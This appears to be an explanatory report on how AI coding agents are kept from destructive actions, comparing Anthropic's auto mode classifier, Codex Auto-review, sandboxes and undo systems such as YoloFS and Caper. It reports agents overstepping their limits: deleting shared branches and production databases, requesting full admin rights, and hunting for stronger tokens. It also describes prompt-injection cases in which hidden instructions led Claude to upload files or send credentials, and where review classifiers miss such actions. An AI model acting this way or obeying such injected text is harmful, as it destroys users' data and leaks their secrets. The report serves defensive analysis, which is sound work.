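In Anthropic's "clean up old branches" incident, the agent selected branches on the shared server by matching their names to a pattern, then issued a command to delete them. The deletion was clearly related to the request, so a check only for relevance to the task would have allowed it. Under auto mode's stricter rule, anything the agent chooses for itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. The engineer had not said which branches were old or whether the shared ones were included, and the deletion was irreversible, so Anthropic expects the classifier to block it.

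The request was clearer in another case from inside Anthropic, where a user asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data. Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account, and auto mode blocked the change because the role granted far more access than the user had requested.

Most of the dangerous actions that got through in Anthropic's tests did so because the classifier, though it usually recognised the danger, mistook something the user had said for permission. For example, "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes) does not authorise a force-push, which overwrites the history of a branch. Approving one action does not authorise a similar one later, either. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

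Withholding command results from the classifier causes a different kind of error. If the user never mentioned job "abc123", the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked the job up or invented it. It would have had similar trouble in the Opus 5 case, because auto mode blocks production migrations by default but the command probably did not show that it was one.

### What 0.4% and 17% mean

In March 2026, Anthropic published two main error rates, one from 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its own employees and the other from 52 real overeager actions.

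| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Overeager actions let through |
|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% |

The second check reduces the number of wrongly blocked actions from about 850 to about 40, which makes auto mode usable for long tasks. But it also lets through about five of the 52 overeager actions that the quick check had caught.

Seventeen per cent of 52 is nine actions. With so few cases, the 95% interval for the miss rate runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or someone later flagged. If overeager actions that nobody notices are also harder for a model to recognise, the true miss rate is higher.

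The 17% is a share of dangerous actions, not of all actions, so the number a user should expect to get through depends on how often the agent attempts dangerous actions. Anthropic did not report that frequency. The table applies both error rates to 10,000 actions, using three assumed frequencies.

| If this share of actions is dangerous | Dangerous actions let through | Dangerous actions blocked | Harmless actions blocked |
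|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 17 | 83 | 40 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.7 | 8.3 | 40 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 40 |

If dangerous actions are as rare as one in 1,000, about five blocks in six are mistakes. Most of these mistakes do little harm, because the agent tries another way. But users can also approve a blocked action, and someone who has seen many mistaken blocks may start approving the actions without reading them, as people do with permission prompts. Blocks are less frequent than prompts, though. At Gusto, a payroll software company, about 10% of sessions included a block.

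In Anthropic's later experiment with paid testers, auto mode missed 11% of the planted commands, which is within the March interval, although those commands were chosen to be clearly dangerous. For another test, Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information, such as whether a repository was public. On attacks that Anthropic had not seen, the new version caught about half of those the earlier one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier one had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

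That is good evidence of improvement against deliberate attacks, but weaker evidence of improvement when an agent misreads a vague request, which is how most of the misses in March happened. Anthropic's August announcement did not include a new miss rate for real overeager actions.

### Tests on ambiguous requests and hidden effects

The first independent test, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), concentrated on vague requests. It used 128 requests to delete old branches, cancel jobs, restart services or remove stored files, which varied in how specific they were, how many targets they covered and how much was at stake. Each simulated system contained both targets the user had authorised and similar ones the agent was supposed to leave alone, such as a colleague's job with nearly the same name. While carrying out the requests in auto mode, Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted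 253 actions that would change something.

| | Unsafe actions | Let through | Safe actions | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by the classifier | 91 | 70.3% | 69 | 31.9% |
| File edits that skip review | 51 | 100% | 42 | 0% |
| All actions | 142 | 81.0% | 111 | 19.8% |

The 95% interval for the overall miss rate is 73.8% to 87.4%. Ji and colleagues stress that their figure does not contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they designed their requests to be hard, whereas Anthropic collected its cases from ordinary work. A user whose requests are often vague can expect a miss rate between the two rates.

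The 70.3% is a better measure of the classifier's judgement than the 81.0%, because more than a third of the actions were edits in the working folder, which auto mode never reviews. Nearly all the unsafe edits occurred in the file-removal tasks, where the agent often could not find the proper command and changed a file listing the stored objects instead. The simulation counted this as a deletion. In a real project, such an edit might not affect the storage, or it might cause damage if another program acts on the list. Anthropic's argument that users can review edits later is weak in the second case, because the damage may happen before anyone looks.

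The classifier also let through 17 of 22 unsafe actions in branch clean-up tasks, Anthropic's own example of what auto mode should block. It did best on restarting services, where auto mode raised the share of tasks that the agent completed safely from 43.8% to 59.4%. Over all 128 requests, that share rose only from 29.7% to 32.8%, because auto mode also stopped some authorised work. Each request ran only once, and a model judged most of the actions, though a person who checked 50 of them agreed with the model on 44.

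Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tested auto mode in October on tasks where the harm can be harder to see. In 682 tasks from the SABER benchmark, the obvious way to carry out a legitimate request causes harm, for example by deleting data. The agent caused harm in 14.8% of these tasks under auto mode and in 19.7% with no approval step. Auto mode had the lowest rate of the six existing systems they tested. In another 102 tasks, the harm was inside a program the user had asked the agent to run. The rates for these tasks were 62.7% under auto mode and 71.6% with no approval step, a difference that could be due to chance.

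One of those tasks shows why such harm is hard to catch. The user asked the agent to run a database migration with `make migrate`, and auto mode allowed it. The project's script then also dropped three tables. Neither the request nor the command mentioned the tables, so a model that judges a command by its wording and not its observed effects had little evidence that they would be dropped.

These results don't measure auto mode as most people use it. Wu, Chen and colleagues used another company's agent and ran Anthropic's classifier on GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model. Their runs without approval also used a different harness, which may account for some of the difference. Ji and colleagues tested the actual classifier in April, but Anthropic has since changed its default model from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5 and given it more information, such as whether a command would discard uncommitted work.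 Neither study shows how often the current classifier is wrong, though both suggest it will do worst on vague requests and hidden effects.

### Review at the edge of the sandbox

OpenAI released its equivalent for Codex in April 2026. Most actions run inside the sandbox without review. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a second agent reviews only requests that would otherwise wait for a person, such as requests to run a command outside the sandbox or open a blocked network connection.

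| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What the second model reviews | Most actions other than reads and edits in the working folder | Requests to go beyond the sandbox or other limits |
| Its material | User's messages, CLAUDE.md, tool calls | Also the agent's visible messages and command results; it can look up missing facts |
| Overeager actions missed in the vendor's test | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases |
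| After repeated blocks | Asks the user after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | Ends the turn after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the design with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and ran without review. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user under manual approval, but the reviewing agent approved 713 of them and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

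OpenAI tested Codex's reviewer on invented cases, so the miss rates in the table do not show that it is better than Claude Code's classifier. The two products also leave different things unreviewed. Claude Code sends a shell command that deletes files inside the project to its classifier, while Codex normally runs it in the sandbox without review. Codex's reviewer can look at the results of earlier commands, which might help it recognise a production database. It also reads the agent's account of what it is doing, which Anthropic deliberately withholds from its classifier.

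Cursor combines the two approaches, using allowlists and sandboxing for many commands and a classifier for the rest. It reports that the classifier blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews, and that about 7% of chats in this mode are interrupted at least once.

The only direct comparison of Claude Code and Codex tested hostile instructions in material that the agent reads. Anthropic commissioned it from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in Claude Code's auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's Auto-review. Most of that difference came from the agents themselves. Without review, attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models and 19.03% of the time against Sol. Auto-review therefore stopped more than two-thirds of the attacks that would have worked on Sol, while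 there were almost no such attacks for auto mode to stop. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the comparison.

### From opt-in preview to default

In March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the mode as an opt-in research preview for Team customers. Anthropic described it as a safer alternative to skipping permissions and recommended using it in isolated environments. Its engineers wrote that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully.

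Five months later, on 14 August, Anthropic made it the default on the Pro, Max and Team plans, as Hall (2026) reported in *PSA*. Enterprise customers and those using Claude through the API or a cloud provider had to opt in at first, so that their administrators could review the change. By late November, it was the default for terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan and provider, except for organisations with Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, which still started in manual approval.

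In late October, Anthropic also began making auto mode the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Many users of those apps are not programmers, and Anthropic noted that the test data in its announcement applied specifically to Claude Code. The published error rates may therefore be a poor guide for someone whose agent sends emails or rearranges a calendar.

Anthropic also changed its argument for auto mode. In March, it compared the classifier mainly with having no check at all. In August, it compared it with a typical user clicking through prompts, and reported that auto mode did as well or better on every measure. The new comparison is a much better reason to make auto mode the default, because most people who keep a default are typical users, but it doesn't resolve the March concern about careful users.

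### Who is safer when the vendor removes the prompt

Auto mode is a clear improvement for people who used auto-approve. According to the March figures, it stops about 83% of overeager actions that would otherwise have gone ahead. In Grigorev's case, it would have blocked `terraform destroy`, which is on the default block list, and he would have had to say what he was destroying to clear the block.

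The new default does not automatically move people out of bypass mode, however. Users can start a session in that mode only through a command-line option or a saved setting, and both override the built-in default. Claude Code may ask these users once whether they want to switch. The new default moves people without asking only if they never chose a mode, and before August those people were using manual approval.

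The change is still an improvement for many users. Those who approve prompts without reading them gain a check that does not depend on their attention. So do users of manual approval who have already allowed every `python` command, because auto mode sends those commands to the classifier.

A careful manual reviewer may be worse off with auto mode. To do better than auto mode, a reviewer must stop more than 83% of overeager actions, though the uncertainty in Anthropic's figure means the threshold could be anywhere from 70% to 91%. No group in the experiments with human reviewers reached 83%, but a developer who knows the system well and reads only a few important prompts a day might. This developer may also know which database a command will reach, which the classifier often cannot tell. Auto mode also allows edits in the working folder without the developer's approval, so the developer cannot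 refuse a bad edit before it takes effect.

The user's wording matters more once the approval prompts are gone. Under manual approval, a user can make a vague request and settle the details when the agent asks, but in auto mode the user has to make clear in the request what they are authorising. Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions, even though the classifier seems to make most of its mistakes on vague requests. Anthropic could reduce this problem by having the agent ask what to delete whenever the user requests a deletion without naming the target.

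Users can also state limits in the conversation. If someone writes "don't push", the classifier treats this as a reason to block pushes it would otherwise allow. But it reads the limit from the conversation each time, so the limit can be lost when the conversation is compacted. Yue believed compaction had removed her instruction to wait. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

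Careful reviewers can switch back to manual approval, and administrators can turn auto mode off for a whole organisation. Many users would do better to stay in auto mode and write ask rules for the few commands they want to see, such as deployments or pushes to a shared branch. Claude Code then shows a prompt for those commands and leaves the routine ones to the classifier. This only works for users who know that the default has changed and which of their commands are dangerous. Claude Code shows a notice of the change once, at the top of the first session that starts in auto mode, and a newcomer who has never seen a permission prompt may not realise what auto mode replaced.

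Even users who benefit from auto mode will encounter its errors if they use it long enough. Anthropic accepts that "any probabilistic defense has a non-zero miss rate" and puts most of its engineering effort into limiting what an agent can access.

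## Limiting what an agent can reach and making its changes undoable

The main alternative to asking before each action is to let the agent work freely where mistakes are contained or reversible, and have the user approve only the rest. A permission prompt helps only if someone recognises the danger from the text of a command. Limiting access works even when a reviewer misjudges the command, because an agent that cannot reach a production database cannot delete it. If the agent's changes can be undone, a mistake that gets past the reviewer can still be reversed if someone notices the damage in time.

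### Boundaries instead of prompts

Of the 21 agent products that Wang and colleagues surveyed, 16 let users set boundaries in advance, such as which folders an agent may open. One of the simplest boundaries is a credential with few permissions. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes this setup in the web version of Claude Code, where the agent runs in a sandbox that never holds the user's real Git credentials. The agent sends its requests with a limited credential to a proxy outside the sandbox, which checks, for example, that the agent is pushing only to the branch set for the session, and then attaches the real token. An agent that searched this sandbox for a stronger Git token, as the PocketOS agent searched for a Railway token, would not find one.

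Users can also limit an agent's access to folders. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, a folder can be read-only, writable, or writable without deletion, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. Under the last option, an agent can presumably still replace a file's contents. In the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, agents overwrote files slightly more often than they deleted them.

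For shell commands, Claude Code's sandbox allows reads, limits writes to the working folder and blocks network access by default. Anthropic reports that this cut permission prompts by 84%. The remaining prompts would mainly be about attempts to go beyond the sandbox. Users may read prompts more carefully when there are fewer of them, but even early in a session, Anthropic's paid testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands.

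The 84% figure measures the reduction in prompts and doesn't measure damage. Auto-approve cuts prompts by nearly 100% without protecting anything, so the reduction is an improvement only if the sandbox prevents the harm that users might have stopped by rejecting those prompts.

### When the sandbox does not fit the work

In 41 of their 290 reports, Zhong and colleagues found a sandbox that was too strict for the work, too loose to prevent harm, or both. Strict sandboxes blocked test suites, project builds and access to the graphics processor. After repeated offers to rerun failed commands without the sandbox, some users turned it off altogether. Inside looser sandboxes, agents deleted project files they were allowed to write to and leaked credentials they were allowed to read.

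Loosening a sandbox so that an agent can do its work tends to weaken the protection the sandbox provides. The code editor Zed now sandboxes its agent's commands by default and forbids them to write to `.git`, the folder where Git stores a project's history. That protects earlier versions if the agent wipes the project. But an ordinary commit writes to that folder, so an agent presumably needs an exception to save its work there.

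A boundary can also fail because of something it has to allow. Claude Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to work, so its network filter allowed that traffic. An outside party then showed Anthropic that instructions hidden in a file could make Claude upload the user's other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The filter allowed these uploads because they went to an approved address. Anthropic fixed this by accepting only requests that carry the session's own token, and concluded that approving a domain means approving everything an agent can do there.

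### Holding changes until the user accepts them

Because a sandbox does not protect the files inside it, Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a filesystem that sits between an agent and the real files and makes the agent's changes provisional. When the agent edits or deletes something, YoloFS records the change separately and leaves the original files as they were, but shows the agent the files as if the change had happened. At the end of the session, the user reviews the changes and accepts or discards them, and the agent cannot accept its own changes.

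YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and gives the agent a list of the files the command created, changed or deleted. If the list looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot. The abandoned changes stay in the record, so the user can inspect them later and the agent can restore them if undoing them was a mistake. Git does something similar for a project's tracked files, but it doesn't cover files outside the project, and an agent can delete the Git history.

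Restoring a snapshot cannot undo an agent's having read a password, so YoloFS asks the user for permission before the agent opens sensitive files. The prompt names the file and the operation, and the user's answer can become a rule for that path, whichever command tries to open it. For example, denying access to an SSH key blocks `cat`, a Python script and a build tool from reading it. If nobody answers in time, YoloFS denies access.

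Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly did damage. Claude Code alone let the damage happen in ten and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In one of these, it ran a supposed code formatter, saw that two documents had disappeared and two source files had changed, went back to the previous snapshot and only then read the script. In the remaining three, it treated the damage as part of the task, as when a deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original.

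YoloFS still held the changes in those three tasks, so a user could have rejected them. The experiment had no human reviewers, however, so it did not test whether users would. The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, which makes an unwanted deletion easy to spot. In a separate speed test based on real work on the Linux kernel, the final step accepted more than 100,000 files. Nobody will read a list that long, so users could tire of the final review just as they tire of the prompts it replaces, unless the software separates the important changes from the rest.

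On 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as copying or deleting a file, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it. The user had to step in an average of 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it. Codex, using its sandbox, also averaged 0.4. These counts include only the times the agent had to wait for the user, so they apparently leave out the final review. YoloFS runs only on Linux, so it would not have helped the photographer whose D: drive Antigravity wiped.

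### Judging a command by what it did

YoloFS relies on the agent to notice its own mistakes. Wu, Chen and colleagues tested this on 102 tasks with hidden damage, using a different model as the agent. The agent reversed changes in 66 runs, and three of those ended in harm. It reversed nothing in the other 36, and 33 of those ended in harm. The overall harm rate of 35.3% seems to be calculated as if no user rejects the changes at the end, so it measures the agent's self-correction, not YoloFS as a whole.

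Their own system, Caper, gives the decision to a second model and lets that model see what the command did. It works in four steps:

1. Caper takes a snapshot of the container, the sealed environment in which the agent works.
2. It runs the command there with the network off, records what happens and holds the output back from the agent.
3. It condenses the record into a short list of effects, such as changed files, attempted connections and reads of secret files. A second model compares this list with the user's request.
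4. If the model approves, the changes stay and the agent gets the output. If not, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

An approved command therefore runs only once. The reviewing model works from evidence that neither a permission prompt nor auto mode provides.

The next table compares harm on the 682 SABER tasks with harm on the 102 hidden-damage tasks. Wu, Chen and colleagues also made a safe version of each hidden-damage task, with the same request and command but a harmless tool for the command to run.

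| | Harm, SABER | Harm, hidden damage | Hidden-damage tasks completed safely | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | 17.6% | |
| Claude Code auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 7.8% | 3.9% |
| YoloFS | 21.2% | 35.3% | 22.5% | |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 40.2% | 2.0% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 60.8% | 1.0% |

The fairest comparison is between auto mode and Caper inside Claude Code, because both used the same agent and the same reviewing model. Caper caused about a third less harm than auto mode on SABER, and almost nine-tenths less on a second set, where the damage was hidden. Wu, Chen and colleagues designed the second set around the weakness that Caper addresses, so the SABER result is probably the better guide to mixed work.

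The results on the safe twins show why evidence of a command's effects matters. When Caper's reviewing model was given only the conversation and the command, it blocked 61.8% of the twins. When it also had to predict the command's effects, harm fell to 3.9%, but it still blocked 61.8% of the twins. When it was given the observed effects, it blocked 1.0%. A strict reviewer can prevent a lot of damage without this evidence, but only by refusing a lot of ordinary work, and users would soon switch it off.

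Caper also caught the `make migrate` command that had dropped three tables under auto mode. It ran the command provisionally and recorded that the database file shrank from 32 KB to 20 KB. The reviewing model blocked the command because it would lose data and there was no backup. The agent then copied the database, ran only the migration script and left the tables intact.

The clue was fairly lucky, because the script had also compacted the database. Some databases keep their file size after losing tables unless someone compacts them. A legitimate migration that removes old data would also shrink the file. More importantly, the database was inside the container. If the command had reached a live database elsewhere, the tables would have been gone before the second model assessed the result, which is why Caper runs commands with the network off. To judge a production migration this way, a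 company has to run it on a copy first.

Caper adds little delay or expense. A typical review took 3.2 seconds, the sandbox added about half a second to each approved command, and the model calls cost about two cents per task. But Caper observes each command only once, so a program that behaves differently on a later run, or that detects the test environment, could still pass review.

### What the platforms changed

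Replit separated development and production databases after its agent deleted Jason Lemkin's records, but the agent's changes can still reach live data in one way. If the agent removes a table or column from the development database, Replit applies the same change to production when the user publishes the app. Before doing so, Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the user try the app on a migrated copy of production, and waits for approval. Human approval is more likely to work here because the user makes one decision, with a warning, and can see the result beforehand. However, a renamed column still loses its data unless the user confirms that it was a rename.

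After the incident, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company could restore an entire project with one click, The Stack reported. According to Replit's *Checkpoints and rollbacks*, however, a rollback restores the development database only if the user selects it, and users have to restore the production database separately. Someone who removes a whole production database has seven days to ask Replit's support staff to restore it.

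A week after the PocketOS deletion, Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced that volumes deleted through the API would stay recoverable for 48 hours, as volumes deleted through the dashboard already did. It explained that "One curl shouldn't be enough to wipe a production database." Abdelwahab added that Railway now also delays deleting a volume's backups, which had seemed to vanish with PocketOS's data. On tokens, he promised only to look again at how users choose their scope, and he wrote that the wider effort was unfinished.

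Railway could have changed how its API deleted volumes sooner. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on its support forum, a customer asked for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. An employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, as the documentation said. Railway knew about this behaviour but apparently treated it as a documented feature until a deletion by an agent drew wide attention to it.

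The delay has also confused people. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon reported that deletions were failing, after repeatedly running the command and still seeing the volumes in the list. The volumes were still within the 48-hour delay. The mistake did no harm, but an agent that misread the list in the same way might look for a more forceful way to delete them.

Abdelwahab wrote that Railway's built-in agent holds all destructive operations for the user to review. But a customer, johanstivenrengifo, reported in *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent* that the agent deleted the database's volume and set up an empty one when asked to analyse a connection error. It is unclear from the report whether the customer had approved a held change without understanding it, and a single complaint is too little evidence to judge the agent by.

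Cursor introduced its main containment measure, a sandbox, before the PocketOS deletion. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* explains that the company chose a sandbox with no network access over a very detailed allowlist so that agents could run commands with fewer interruptions. By February 2026, Cursor was describing versions for macOS, Linux and Windows. A command confined in this way could not have sent the PocketOS request, so the agent's `curl` must have run outside such a sandbox or with network access allowed. In May, a few weeks after the deletion, Cursor made review by a model its recommended default, but it is unclear whether the deletion influenced that decision.

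### What an undo cannot bring back

Researchers are extending snapshots beyond files. *StateFork* (2026), from Columbia University's DAPLab, describes open-source software that can branch and restore a whole computer-use environment. But restoring a snapshot can't undo effects outside that environment, and many of the actions people most regret have their effects there.

Restoring a snapshot after an agent has sent an email may remove the agent's record of the message, but the recipient still has it, so the protection has to come before delivery. One safeguard is to let the agent write drafts but not send them. Another is a mail service that holds outgoing messages for ten minutes so the user can cancel them.

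A leaked key is harder to contain, because whoever receives it can copy it at once. The owner can cancel and replace the key, but that does not reverse what someone has already done with it. In Wu, Chen and colleagues' SABER test, YoloFS did no better than having no approval step, which they attribute to credentials the agent had already sent. Review before the action may not help either. In a February 2026 Anthropic exercise, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a routine-looking prompt that included sending the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, a reviewer that checks for the user's permission would have had little reason to object. Anthropic concluded that only the environment could have stopped the transfer, by blocking it or keeping the credentials out of reach.

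Payments can sometimes be refunded, but a refund is a second transaction that depends on the seller. Undoing the agent's local work can even lead to a duplicate purchase. If Operator had bought the eggs and the user had then restored a snapshot from before the purchase, the agent's record would no longer show an order, and it might buy the eggs again. AI Engineer, a conference for programmers, describes the same problem in ordinary payment software, where rerunning a task can charge the customer twice if the record of the first charge is lost. To prevent this, the payment service itself has to recognise the repeated request.

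When an agent deletes something at an outside provider, only the provider can offer an undo. YoloFS could have restored every file on the PocketOS computer, but not the database. With Railway's new deletion delay, the database would have been recoverable for 48 hours. PocketOS would have noticed the loss at once because its customers could not find their bookings, but a company whose agent deleted a rarely used archive might not notice for weeks.

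YoloFS allows file operations it can reverse and asks before allowing the rest. To extend this sensible rule to outside services, the harness needs information from each service about which operations can't be undone. Few agents can get that information reliably today, and the same command may be reversible on one account and permanent on another.

### Whether easier recovery leads to more delegation

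Users have less reason to check for mistakes when those mistakes do less damage. For a developer who catches 60% of harmful actions, a prompt that could lead to a $10,000 loss is worth reading if the risk of harm is above about 1 in 24,000. If an undo recovers nine-tenths of the loss, that threshold rises to about 1 in 2,400, so the developer can reasonably skip many prompts they used to read.

Companies that sell containment and recovery expect this to happen. Docker promotes its sandboxes as a way to run agents in YOLO mode, step away and stop worrying about damage. Neon, which supplied Replit's databases, told users that rollback lets them work with the agent "without fear". These advertisements show what the sellers think customers want, but not what customers did afterwards.

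Anthropic says that a year earlier it would have rejected outright giving Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, and that such access is now routine. It writes that "a tight perimeter also means you can relax oversight". But it credits better models and safeguards with making failures less likely, and says that the potential damage has grown. Its example therefore shows that delegation increased alongside safety measures, but not that the ability to undo changes caused the increase. A proper test would give a randomly chosen half of users an undo feature and compare the permissions that the two halves grant over the following months.

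Delegating more to an agent becomes a problem when it extends to actions the undo doesn't cover. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 unreviewed actions a month, 990 on local files and ten at outside services, and one in 1,000 of each kind is harmful. A harmful local action costs $50 and a harmful outside one costs $10,000. The expected loss is about $150 a month, of which $100 comes from the outside actions. A perfect undo for local files reduces the total to $100. But if the user then feels safe enough to let the agent take three times as many unreviewed actions of both kinds, the expected loss rises to $300, about twice what it was without the undo.

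In this example, undo leaves the user better off as long as unreviewed outside actions increase by less than about 50%. A user who delegates ten times as much local work but still approves every email, payment and remote deletion keeps the full benefit of undo. Auto-approve, however, uses one setting for both local and outside actions.
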